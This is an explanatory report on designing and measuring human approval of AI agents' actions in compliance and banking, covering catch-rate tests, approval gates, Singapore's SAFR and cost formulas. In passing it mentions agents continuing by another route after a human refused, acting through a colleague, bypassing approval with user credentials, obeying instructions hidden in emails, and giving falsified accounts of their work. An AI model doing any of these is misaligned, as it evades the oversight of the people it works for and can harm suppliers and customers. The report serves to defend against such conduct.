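The resulting interval is about 46% to 72%. The company can therefore say that its reviewers miss many errors, but it can't tell whether they stop slightly less than half or nearly three-quarters. If they stopped 120 of 200 errors, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. A test with 50 errors is much too small for judging individuals. If five analysts each receive ten of the errors, one who stops six has an interval of roughly 31% to 83%. Hsu and colleagues warn that such tests need protections for employees and safeguards against punitive use.

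The company also needs to count how often reviewers reject correct proposals, since someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. This matters for automated reviewers too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks and found that elaborate records of how the work was done made some overseers reject correct work, but didn't cause them to miss errors.

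Many companies will be tempted to use figures they already have. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because a low override rate or short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Both can show where to look, but neither measures the catch rate. In this invented comparison, two teams each review 1,000 notices:

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
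| Wrong notices from the agent | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong notices stopped | 20 | 20 |
| Correct notices rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong notices sent | 0 | 80 |

The company would see the same override rate with either team. It could learn which team it has only by finding out how many notices were wrong before review.

Response times are just as ambiguous. An expert may need only ten seconds for an easy case, and a slow response may mean that the reviewer took a break. Very short times are the most informative, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

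A planted-error test has weaknesses. Reviewers may warn one another, or become more careful because they meet errors more often than usual. The company can plant only mistakes it has thought of. A rejection also may not stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then carried on another way. The company should therefore check whether the rejected notice went out later in another form. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

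### When review is worth having

Reviewers can catch more errors when they have information that a bare recommendation would leave out. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped far more harmful requests when they could see the user's instruction and the agent's earlier steps. In Australia's penalty system for job seekers, officers overturned 27% of the reported failures they investigated, after talking to the people concerned. Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too broad if it implies that no design helps.

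Explanations from the AI are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase people's reliance on the AI, and that they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also helps. The company could require the manager to say whether the supplier has sent a newer certificate before she sees the draft. To answer honestly, she would have to open the inbox or phone the supplier. If the company recorded her first answers, it could also measure automation bias directly by counting how often she was right at first and then accepted a wrong draft.

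*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that such measures may lead reviewers to discount correct output, which would give up some of the benefit of using AI. Too much suspicion of the agent is harmless when a supplier's insurance is in order, but if it leads a reviewer to dismiss a correct warning that the insurance has lapsed, it can harm someone who is later hurt in an accident.

A mediocre catch rate can still be useful. If an agent gets 30 of 1,000 notices wrong and reviewers stop 60% of those, they spare 18 suppliers a false accusation. But review can also create the false security Green worries about, if it leads the company to choose a riskier agent. Suppose a more restricted agent would have gotten only 10 notices wrong, but the company chose the riskier one because people would check its work. After review, 12 wrong notices still go out, more than the restricted agent would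 have sent without review.

Human reviewers can also answer for decisions, which a catch rate doesn't measure. A manager who signs a notice can explain her decision, like the HSBC officer who testified in the Shah case. She can also withdraw the notice and ask why the agent got it wrong. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to refuse to sign. Otherwise, as Green feared, the company is just using her as someone to blame.

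Green did not want governments to replace human oversight with fully automated decisions. He proposed that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The agency would have to publish this justification and win public approval before using the algorithm. A measured catch rate, reported with its interval and the rate of wrongly rejected proposals, would be part of the evidence that the oversight works.

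## How is an approval step built into an agent's workflow?

A manager can stop a wrong notice only if the workflow holds it for her review. Most public examples of AI workflows don't do this. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 workflows from n8n, an open-source platform where people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Only 167 of them, or 2.78%, had a human approval step between the language model and an external action.

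Each box, called a node, does one job, such as calling a model, checking a condition or sending an email. The platform stores a workflow as a text file that lists the nodes, their settings and the connections between them. Tang and colleagues collected these files from n8n's public template library, kept those with a language model and at least two working nodes, and removed duplicates. Their software started at each model node, followed the connections for up to six steps to look for a node that acts on an outside service, and recorded what lay between the two.

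| Between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic steps, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing that the software detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Human approval on at least one route | 167 | 2.78% |
| No external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model node that the software could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

A workflow needed only one approved route to be placed in the third row, so a template that requires approval to send an email but not to make a payment would count as human-approved. Other features of the method make approval look rarer than it is. The 2.78% is a share of all the workflows, including those with no external action to approve. Among the 4,268 in which the model's output could reach an external action, the share is 3.9%. "External action" also covers writing to a spreadsheet or database, which often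 needs no approval. The software counted only explicit signs of human control, such as a dedicated approval node or the phrase "wait for approval", so it could miss workflows like the template that saves replies as Gmail drafts for someone to send by hand.

Automatic steps can make a workflow safer without human review. One template extracts figures from invoices, repairs badly formatted output, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. It sends only ambiguous cases to a person. But these checks mainly catch malformed, inconsistent or duplicate data, so a wrong amount in the right format could pass all of them.

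A workflow file doesn't record what happens when the workflow runs, such as how long an approver looks at the screen, or whether anyone uses the template at all. Many public templates may be demonstrations or tutorials, and many companies keep their working versions private, so the study can't show how often a bank's agents act without approval. But someone who starts from one of these templates will usually have no approval step unless they add one.

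### An instruction is not a permission

The quickest way to add an approval step is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "Never send a notice of default without a manager's approval." The model will probably comply most of the time, but it has to interpret the instruction. It might misclassify a notice of default as a reminder, or treat a manager's "looks fine" about another supplier as approval. It might also follow a fake instruction hidden in an incoming email.

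Approval software can have a milder form of the same weakness. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, illustrate their framework with an agent that answers customers' emails and must ask for approval "after email is generated". A language model reads the activity log and judges whether the agent has reached that point. In the published log it judges correctly and the email is held for approval, but if it judged wrongly, the software might never ask. Cheng and colleagues did not evaluate the agent. A fixed rule that holds every notice of default would remove this risk, and a model could still hold additional messages, as long as it can't release any.

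A company doesn't have to rely on the model to follow instructions if the agent can't send emails itself. The agent can save drafts in a queue, while a separate program holds the password or digital key for the email account and sends only drafts with a recorded approval. Even if the agent completely misunderstands its task, it can only fill the queue with bad drafts. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes this kind of boundary between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which the agent can't bypass. Besanson (2026) argues that companies still commonly attach their controls to prompts, dashboards or later documentation, so they often check an obligation only after the agent has acted. His design checks each action before it runs, monitors it while it runs and audits it afterwards.

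This separation costs money because somebody has to build and maintain the sending program. The program also needs strong protection, since whoever controls it can send anything. The separation slows down changes too, because a company that wants its agent to send letters as well as emails has to build a second controlled route.

The separation fails if the agent has another way to act. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) points out that programming agents such as Claude Code typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass an approval system and act directly. In compliance work, such a route may be harder to see. Suppose the agent can't send email but can change a supplier's status to "in default", and the purchasing system automatically sends a notice to every supplier with that status. Permission to edit the record then lets the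 agent trigger the notice. An agent can also act through a colleague, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in a simulation when it helped an employee post the model's evidence. The company therefore has to trace what each permission can set off in other systems.

In comments on the Financial Stability Board's website, JPMorganChase lists controls of this kind for its own agents. An agent gets only the permissions its task requires (least-privilege access), other controls operate while it runs, and it must escalate beyond certain limits. Under a rule in the documentation of Vexa, a software product, an agent that works from an email or a web page may only propose actions, because an attacker could have written the text. An agent that handles insurance alerts has to read suppliers' emails, so under this rule it could never send a notice on its own.

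### What the manager agrees to

The sending program needs a record of exactly what the manager approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a log entry such as "Alice approved" is too vague because it doesn't identify the text, the policy in force or the steps that produced the draft. Suppose she approves a friendly reminder at ten o'clock and the agent rewrites it as a notice of default at eleven. A program that checks only for an approval under the supplier's name would send the notice.

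To avoid sending text that was changed after approval, the program can calculate a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the approved text and compare it with the hash of the text it is about to send. Even a one-character change produces a different hash. The hash should also cover the recipient and the attachments, because a notice that is correct for one company would be false if sent to another with a similar name. The drawback is that even correcting a comma voids the approval. In *Guarded Commits*, a reviewer can make the correction herself, and the record links the original draft, her change and the final text, so she doesn't have to approve it twice.

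An approved notice can also become wrong while its text stays the same. The sentence "we have received no current certificate" becomes false when the certificate arrives, but its hash doesn't change. The approval should list the facts behind the notice, such as the expiry date in the database, the version of the contract and the supplier's latest message, and the program should check them again before sending. The program can also let every approval expire after a day, to limit the damage from changes nobody thought to list. But if approvals expire too often, the manager may stop reading the notices that come back to her.

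The manager should see the exact text, the recipient, the evidence and the consequence, which here is a ten-day deadline after which the company may end the contract. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers stopped more harmful requests when they had such details. The approval software should take these details from the stored draft and the original records instead of relying on the agent's summary, because an agent is unlikely to mention an inbox it never opened. Reading them takes time, and if a manager spends ten minutes instead of one on each of 1,000 notices a year, the company pays for an extra 150 hours.

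### When nobody answers

If the manager is on holiday when a draft arrives, the company could treat two days of silence as consent. That would keep the work moving, but notices would go out unread when staff are absent or overloaded. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar rule for people it accused, and its software recorded fraud when they did not reply.

One of the n8n templates has a better arrangement, in which an AI agent improves a text submitted through a form and the workflow then sends an approval request by email or the messaging app Slack. If the reviewer approves the text, it is published. If the reviewer rejects it, it goes to a separate step, and if nobody answers in time, the request passes to a manager. The manager may not answer either, so a company needs a final deadline after which the proposal expires unsent. The drawback is that a supplier who really has no insurance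 may keep working in the meantime.

If the step that checks for approval fails because of a software error, the workflow has to stop, just as it does when the reviewer doesn't respond. Builders on n8n can let a workflow continue after one of its nodes (steps) fails. That setting is convenient for a node that only fetches background information, but it is unsuitable for the node that checks for approval.

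### Delays, limits and a second signature

A delay between approval and sending gives the manager time to change her mind and allows late information to arrive. A four-hour delay makes little difference to a notice with a ten-day deadline, but it could let a fraudulent payment leave the bank before anyone stops it. The delay achieves little unless the program repeats its checks at the end or somebody uses the time to look again.

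A volume limit reduces the harm from one error repeated across many cases. Suppose a database update swaps days and months, and the agent concludes that 600 suppliers have let their insurance lapse. Because the drafts look alike, a busy manager might approve them in bulk, as former Cigna employees said the insurer's doctors did with denials. If the gate releases at most ten notices of default a day, at most ten suppliers receive a false one before someone has to look into the backlog of 590.

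The limit can be fairly tight without causing many false alarms. If a company normally sends four such notices a day and they arise independently, the number on a given day roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The chance of more than ten is

1 − Σ e⁻⁴4ᵏ/k!, summed from k = 0 to 10, or about 0.3%.

The company would exceed its limit by chance on less than one working day a year. But insurance policies often expire together at the end of a month or year, so genuine notices would bunch up and the limit would hold them back more often. The company also has to count notices across all its agents, since ten agents with separate limits could send 100 a day.

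For the most serious steps, such as ending a contract, a company can require two people to approve. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. But two people who read the same incomplete file tend to miss the same errors, and each may rely on the other to have checked. A second approver is more useful when checking a different source, for example by phoning the supplier. Requiring two approvals at least doubles the staff time, and the company needs a deputy for each approver so that one absence doesn't hold up these steps.

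### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* combines several of these measures. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat approval as part of a transaction, a database term for a group of steps that ends with a check before anything becomes final. In their main example, an agent proposes a change to a company's software. A person examines the change and the test results before the irreversible step, which is merging the change into the protected version.

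At the start, a program called the transaction manager fixes the policy version and notes which approvals already exist in a ledger, a record to which programs can add entries but not alter old ones. Another program checks the agent's plan to make sure that every route to the irreversible step passes the right kind of approval. The reviewer then sees a fixed set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the proposal. Her decision goes into the ledger with the evidence, her identity and the time. Finally, a program called the adapter, which alone holds the credential for the action, carries it out if four conditions hold:

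1. The workflow followed a route in the checked plan and passed the approval step that this route requires.
2. The reviewer decided under the policy version and ledger state that the transaction fixed at the start.
3. The text or file going out is identical to the one she approved.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking her, the reuse or the rule met its own conditions.

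An earlier approval can be reused only if the policy and the relevant evidence match and the earlier reviewer still has the authority to approve. When an approval is reused, the system writes a new approval record instead of pointing to the old one. Supplier notices would rarely qualify, because each depends on its own certificate and dates. For notices that don't qualify, the gate would save no review time but would still enforce approval.

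The design also handles failed connections. If the email service stops responding after an approval, it may be unclear whether the notice went out. The adapter tries again with an identifying number derived from the approval, so that a service that checks for such numbers won't send the notice twice. Some services don't check for them and could still send a duplicate.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on artificial plans and records of past decisions, but not in a working organisation. In a test of 999 plans, the plan checker accepted all the sound ones and rejected all those with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of step, or approval on only some routes. The researchers generated both the plans and the faults, so the test shows that the checker works as they intended, but not whether an agent could get around the adapter. In another test, the system reproduced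 the correct hash for all 252,386 records that included the final text. An auditor could therefore confirm what people had approved, but not how carefully they had read it.

The largest test used 271,035 past decisions to estimate how many reviews a company could skip by reusing earlier decisions and adding automatic rules.

| Past decisions | Records | Skipped through reuse alone | Skipped through reuse and rules | Skipped cases in which people had decided differently |
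| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to merge code written by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Whether to publish or edit machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Whether to accept AI suggestions while writing | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | About 38% |

The last column combines reuse and rules, although the writing test had no rule to add. A different decision doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong, because translators had sometimes only smoothed a clumsy sentence. But one rule stood out because people had decided differently in about 63% of the extra reviews it skipped. It let short translations through without review if they came from low-risk subject areas and passed automatic checks of terms and structure. Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the problem to this rule because the ledger recorded why each review was skipped. A company that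 wants to exempt "routine" notices from approval could first test the exemption on its past decisions in the same way.

The records contained no proof of reviewers' authority, and the researchers did not compare their system with an ordinary approval process. Their design also leaves out approval by more than one person. They acknowledge that a valid approval doesn't make the decision correct.

In the invented supplier's case, a certificate could also arrive after the manager's approval. It would not change the route, the policy, the ledger or the text of the notice, so all four conditions would still hold and the adapter would send a notice that had become wrong. To prevent this, the company would have to add a check of the facts immediately before sending.

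### Singapore's SAFR framework

In *Guarded Commits*, a policy has already determined which steps need approval. Singapore's SAFR framework instead decides whether each action needs approval when the agent proposes it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that can act on their own, such as by initiating payments, approving credit or filing regulatory reports.

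Under SAFR, an agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* (2026), the system first checks the agent's identity against a register, then compares the proposed action with the institution's controls. These controls may come from the institution's own policies, regulation, product rules or a customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" then chooses one of four outcomes, and the system records the decision in a log that reveals any tampering. The name is slightly confusing in compliance work, because the engine decides whether an action may go ahead, not how to resolve an alert.

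The examples in this table are invented.

| Outcome | What happens to the action | In the supplier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead | The agent asks the supplier for its current certificate |
| Observe | It goes ahead, and the system flags it for review | The agent sends a second request in firmer words |
| Escalate | It waits for a person | The agent proposes a notice of default |
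| Deny | It does not go ahead | An unregistered agent tries to send a notice |

A manager could mistake "Observe" for a form of approval, but the supplier may already have the message by the time she sees the flag.

Boksic (2026) reports in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* that the engine weighs five factors: whether the action can be reversed, how much money it involves, how severely it affects the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A notice of default involves no payment, so an institution that looked mainly at the amount of money might let it through. The engine can judge how unusual an action is only if the institution already has a record of normal behaviour. With such a record, 600 notices in one morning would stand out even if each looked harmless.

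Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that monitors traffic between programs, so he has a commercial interest in the weaknesses he describes. Still, one of them comes from the white paper itself. An attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but internally consistent account of its work. Boksic recommends comparing that account with an independent record of what the agent did. The comparison would also help when there is no attacker. If the supplier's agent claimed to have searched the inbox, the record would show whether it had.

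Institutions can add SAFR to their systems by building agents that produce the required record before each action or by installing a gateway that intercepts existing agents' requests, according to Fintech News Singapore. A gateway makes the approval step harder to omit by accident, provided that every request passes through it. But it may receive only the request, such as one to send an email, and not the evidence behind it, which the approver needs most.

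The white paper also criticises how institutions currently refer cases to people. In a passage that Boksic quotes, it describes escalation as often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. If someone misses the message, the lapse goes unrecorded and the system has no defined next step.

Companies including Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and Manulife contributed examples of how SAFR is used. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports tests in which agents made routine payments within set limits, reviewed documents and drafted material for clients. Rajah & Tann Asia describes benefits such as faster and more consistent reviews, but gives no figures for errors stopped or harmless actions delayed. The examples show that institutions can apply SAFR to real tasks, but not whether it reduces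 mistakes.

SAFR isn't binding. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and it doesn't predict future rules. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that MAS was still finalising its broader guidelines on AI risk management but told parliament on 5 August that they will cover AI agents. A Singapore bank can therefore ignore SAFR's four outcomes, but it will still have to explain how it controls its agents.

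### The supplier's notice at the gate

Suppose the company combines the two designs and adds a final check of the facts. In this version, the supplier has renewed its insurance on time but doesn't email the certificate until Monday afternoon.

1. At 9:00 on Monday, the agent takes up the alert. It reads the contract and the database, searches the inbox for a newer certificate and finds none.
2. At 9:05, the agent submits a draft notice of default with the recipient, the contract clause and its evidence. It has no permission to send the notice.
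3. The gate confirms the agent's identity, compares the recipient with the address for notices in the contract, and checks that the company hasn't reached its daily limit. A fixed rule then holds the draft because it is a notice of default.
4. At 11:00, the manager reads the draft, the evidence and the consequence. She corrects a clause number and approves the notice. If she hadn't answered by Tuesday evening, the request would have gone to her deputy, and after another day it would have expired.
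5. The gate stores her name, a hash of the corrected text and recipient, the versions of the contract and the policy, and the time of the last inbox search. It schedules the notice for 15:00.
6. At 13:20, the supplier emails its certificate. Nobody at the company opens the message.
7. At 15:00, the sending program compares the notice with the stored hash, and they match. It then repeats the inbox search and finds a new message from the supplier. The approval lapses, and the notice stays in the queue.
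8. The agent reads the certificate and proposes to update the database and close the alert. The manager checks the name of the insured company, the dates and the amount of cover before she agrees, because a wrong closure could leave the company with an uninsured supplier.

The sending program only has to check whether the supplier has written since the last search, which ordinary software can do reliably. It doesn't have to interpret the certificate in step 7. But an invoice or an out-of-office reply would also void the approval. The company could restrict the check to messages with attachments, but the check would then miss an email that promises the certificate by tomorrow.

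In the original version of the case, the certificate was already in the inbox when the alert appeared. The search in step 1 would have found it, so the notice would never have reached the manager. The rule about where the agent must look, rather than the manager's signature, would have protected the supplier. If the supplier had instead sent the certificate to an employee who has since left, the agent and the sending program would both search the wrong inbox, and the manager would probably approve a false notice.

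The certificate could also arrive at 15:01, just after the notice has gone out. A longer delay makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The company can reduce the harm if the notice names someone who reads replies and can suspend the deadline.

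## Which actions can an agent be allowed to take alone?

In the invented supplier example, the company's gate holds every notice of default for a manager but lets a request for a current certificate go out immediately. The company also has to decide whether a person must review each of the other actions the agent could take, from closing an alert to stopping a payment. It can't avoid these decisions by sending everything to a person, because people review less well when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, also warns of this.

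### Six criteria

The table lists six criteria for deciding which actions an agent can take alone, with invented examples, and compares them with the agentic AI framework from Singapore's IMDA. The framework lists factors that make a use case riskier and, separately, the points at which a person should approve an action.

| Criterion | Favours letting the agent act alone | Favours asking a person first | In IMDA's framework |
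| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversibility | Adding a note to a case file | Sending a notice of default | A risk factor and a reason for approval |
| Reach outside the organisation | Updating an internal checklist | Writing to a supplier's bank | Access to external systems is a risk factor |
| Legal effect | Asking for a document | Starting a ten-day deadline | Approval for actions that may trigger liability |
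| Size of harm | A supplier answers a needless email | A café owner can't pay her staff | Low tolerance for error is a risk factor; approval for high-stakes actions |
| How soon someone would notice an error | The recipient objects the same day | An uninsured supplier causes an accident two years later | Not among the risk factors |
| The agent's measured error rate | One error in 5,000 cases | One error in 50 cases, or no measurement | Not among the risk factors |

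IMDA describes its list of factors as incomplete, and recommends testing and monitoring elsewhere in the framework. The list uses features that make errors more likely, such as a complex task or an agent's freedom to choose its own steps, instead of a measured error rate. A company has little other evidence before launch. After 1,000 cases it can count the agent's errors, and an agent that got 30 cases wrong needs closer supervision than one that got two wrong, however simple the task looked.

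A company can reverse a wrong action only after noticing it was wrong, so the time it takes to notice matters. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and people handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

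Dayos treats requests for access to its systems as fully reversible and audits a sample of the automated cases every two weeks. But if the agent lets the wrong person in, the company can withdraw the access at the next audit but can't take back what that person has already copied. The person who made the request also confirms the result, so this check would not catch an intruder.

The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar gap. It sends an action to a person if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it costs more than a set amount. The list includes sending emails, so the rule would hold the supplier's notice for review. But it could let the agent close an alert about a supplier that really is uninsured, because closing an alert costs nothing and can technically be undone, and an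 agent that had misread the certificate might be quite confident.

Spending limits are easy to enforce. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, has its human resources director set a ceiling for the total payroll transfer before each monthly run, and hardware blocks anything above it. Bank customers also seem to like such limits. In a McKinsey survey, 72% of customers who use AI would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap the approvals it makes alone at $500, according to CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*. In compliance work, though, an agent can do great harm without spending any money, for example by sending a false accusation.

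*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write, attack and defend software, calls reversibility the most important criterion because an error that can be undone does less lasting harm. Its criteria also include whether a check independent of the model can verify the result, and whether an opponent can influence what the system reads. For example, ordinary software can compare an expiry date with today's date, but it can't tell whether a payment makes sense for a café. A supplier without insurance might forge a certificate, so an error rate measured on honest suppliers may greatly understate the rate for dishonest ones.

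### What a review is worth

A company can estimate whether it should pay someone to approve an action in advance. Approval is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, *r* is the reviewers' catch rate, *L* is the loss from a wrong action, *c* is the cost of one review and *d* is the cost of the delay. The left side is the loss that an average review prevents, because only a share *p* of the proposals are wrong and the reviewers stop only a share *r* of those.

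In this invented example, the agent gets 2% of its messages wrong, reviewers stop 60% of the errors, and review and delay together cost £10 per message.

| Message | Loss if wrong | Value of one review | Cost of review and delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of default | £5,000 | 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60 | £10 |
| Reminder | £20 | 0.02 × 0.6 × £20 = £0.24 | £10 |

The company should review the notices and let the agent send the reminders without review. Reviewing 1,000 reminders would cost £10,000 and prevent £240 in losses. With these figures, review saves money only when a wrong action would cost more than about £833.

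*L* should include the supplier's losses, such as the lawyer's fee and the delayed credit, even if the company never has to pay them. A company that counted only its own losses might set *L* at £500 for a notice of default. The review would then be worth £6, and the company would send the notice without review.

The result also depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers stop only 14% of the errors, about the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, reviewing a notice is worth £14. At 5%, it is worth £5, which no longer covers the cost. Before giving up on review, the company should try sending its reviewers fewer and better-prepared cases. It can plant known errors to measure whether that helps.

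Error rates can be much higher than 2%. The bank in The Tribune's report required 80% accuracy from its onboarding agent, so it would have accepted a *p* of up to 20%. At that error rate, reviewing a notice of default would be worth £600, but reviewing a reminder would be worth £2.40, which is still less than the review would cost.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a related model for the share of actions, *a*, that an agent should take without review. With *c*ᵣ for the cost of a review and *h* for the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

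*T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

*β* describes how strongly errors spread, for example when one agent relies on another's wrong entry. If *β* is zero, total cost is lowest when everything is reviewed if the harm *h* is greater than the review cost *c*ᵣ, and when nothing is reviewed if *h* is smaller. If errors do spread, total cost is lowest when the share of actions the agent takes alone is *a* = (*c*ᵣ − *h*)/(2*βh*), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In the examples given, the agent should take 78% of actions alone when the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80% of the review cost. These percentages come from a conceptual model, not from data. The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm, so it overstates the benefit of review.

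Review can be the largest running cost. In *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of customer service in banking. The estimate leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and doesn't cover compliance work. A large share doesn't necessarily mean that review is wasteful. If the model costs £3 per notice and the review £9, oversight makes up 75% of the variable cost, yet each review in the example above prevents £60 of losses.

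McKinsey would expect experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. Reviewing only that share saves money, but an EU bank that let the agent accept or refuse the other customers alone would have to stop doing so by July 2027, when the new anti-money-laundering rules apply. McKinsey also advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person. The invented company could have suppliers upload certificates through a form that updates the database, which would prevent many of the false alerts.

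### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each action separately, but one fault can cause many errors at once. If a database update swaps days and months and the agent sends 600 false notices in a morning, the company and its suppliers lose £3 million. A daily limit on notices protects them better than another reviewer, who might be misled by the same swapped dates and approve all 600.

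Reviewers also block correct actions. Suppose they reject 10% of the correct notices, and each wrong rejection costs £100 because an uninsured supplier keeps working for longer. This adds 0.98 × 0.1 × £100 = £9.80 to the average cost of a review, raising it from £10 to £19.80. The notice of default is still worth reviewing, but an action with an *L* of £1,000 no longer is, because reviewing it prevents only £12 of losses.

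For closing alerts, the main difficulty is that nobody knows *L*, the cost to society of a missed case. In the invented bank with 10,000 alerts, 20 of the agent's 9,000 closures were wrong, or 0.22%. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong closures, reviewing a closure is worth about £7 if a missed case costs society £5,000, and about £67 if it costs £50,000. At £10 per review, the bank should check none of the closures in advance under the first assumption and all of them under the second.

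Money is also a poor measure of some losses. The Australian job seekers whose benefits were unlawfully cancelled typically lost about A$1,445. With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 60%, reviewing such a case is worth about A$17, so a one-hour conversation with an officer at A$80 would cost more than it is worth. Officers actually overturned 27% of the reported failures, so the conversations would have been worthwhile. But a person's right to be heard shouldn't depend on this calculation, which tends to favour people with more money to lose. Where the law requires a human decision, the company has to provide one regardless of the calculation.

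Wei You Pan of the database vendor MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank may also need a checkpoint for audit or accountability, even if reviewers rarely change anything. He adds that the bank should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. Without that explanation, a bank could defend almost any approval step as accountability.

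### When waiting does the damage

For some actions, *d* is the largest number in the formula. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, nobody can approve the action in advance, and the organisation must either let the system act alone or not automate the action.

The case for letting an agent act alone is clearest when fraud is in progress. Banks in the euro area have to complete an instant transfer within ten seconds, while an analyst might need ten minutes to judge a suspicious one. In a hypothetical British case, a caller posing as bank staff persuades a retired teacher to send £9,000 to a "safe account". Once the money arrives, the thief can move it on within minutes. If the agent needed an analyst's approval to stop the payment, it would probably act too late.

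Sanctions can require similar speed. When a government freezes someone's assets, banks generally have to comply as soon as the freeze takes effect, and they may be unable to recover a payment that leaves while an analyst is reading the file. But many alerts concern people who merely share a name with someone on a sanctions list. An agent can hold the payment while a person compares dates of birth and other details.

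Deadlines for reporting data breaches are a weaker argument for letting an agent act alone. Under the GDPR, a company that learns of a personal data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It may supply missing details later. If a privacy officer needs two hours to check the report, 70 hours remain for the rest of the work. An agent can save time by gathering the facts, and the company can have someone on call at weekends to check the report before the deadline.

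### A hold followed by review

A temporary hold stops a payment at once and leaves the final decision to a person. British law has allowed longer holds since October 2024. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that a domestic transfer results from fraud may delay it until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The bank can use the time to contact the customer or the police, and must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons.

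The hold gives the bank time to phone the teacher. But if she was really sending her daughter the deposit for a flat, the sale could fall through before anyone calls. A hold on a whole account does more harm. If an agent freezes the invented café owner's account on Friday evening, she can't pay her staff on Saturday, even if an analyst lifts the freeze on Monday. Such a hold may legally count as a decision in its own right, which is how the Dutch regulator treated Uber's temporary suspensions.

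An agent's power to place holds needs limits. A hold should cover a single payment if that is enough to prevent the loss, and it should end at a fixed time that the agent can't extend. The customer should be told how to reach a person, unless telling them would break the law.

The bank also needs enough staff to review the holds promptly. If its agents place 60 holds an hour and its analysts clear 40, then 160 payments are waiting after eight hours. Even if no more arrive, the last customer in the queue waits another four hours.

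The bank must also decide what happens if the time runs out before anyone has looked. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when the people who approve it are unreachable. This works for a notice of default, which stays unsent, but not for a hold, because the agent has already acted. Releasing the payment may give £9,000 to a thief, while continuing to hold it turns a short hold into an indefinite freeze that no person has approved. The bank could warn the customer and release ordinary payments when the hold expires. It can't do that with money it must freeze under sanctions law, so it needs someone on duty to review those cases.

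### How many good cases are enough?

A company can begin by approving every action of a certain type and drop the requirement if the agent performs well. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit for the error rate at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that handles 100 cases without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 cases in total if one error turns up. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

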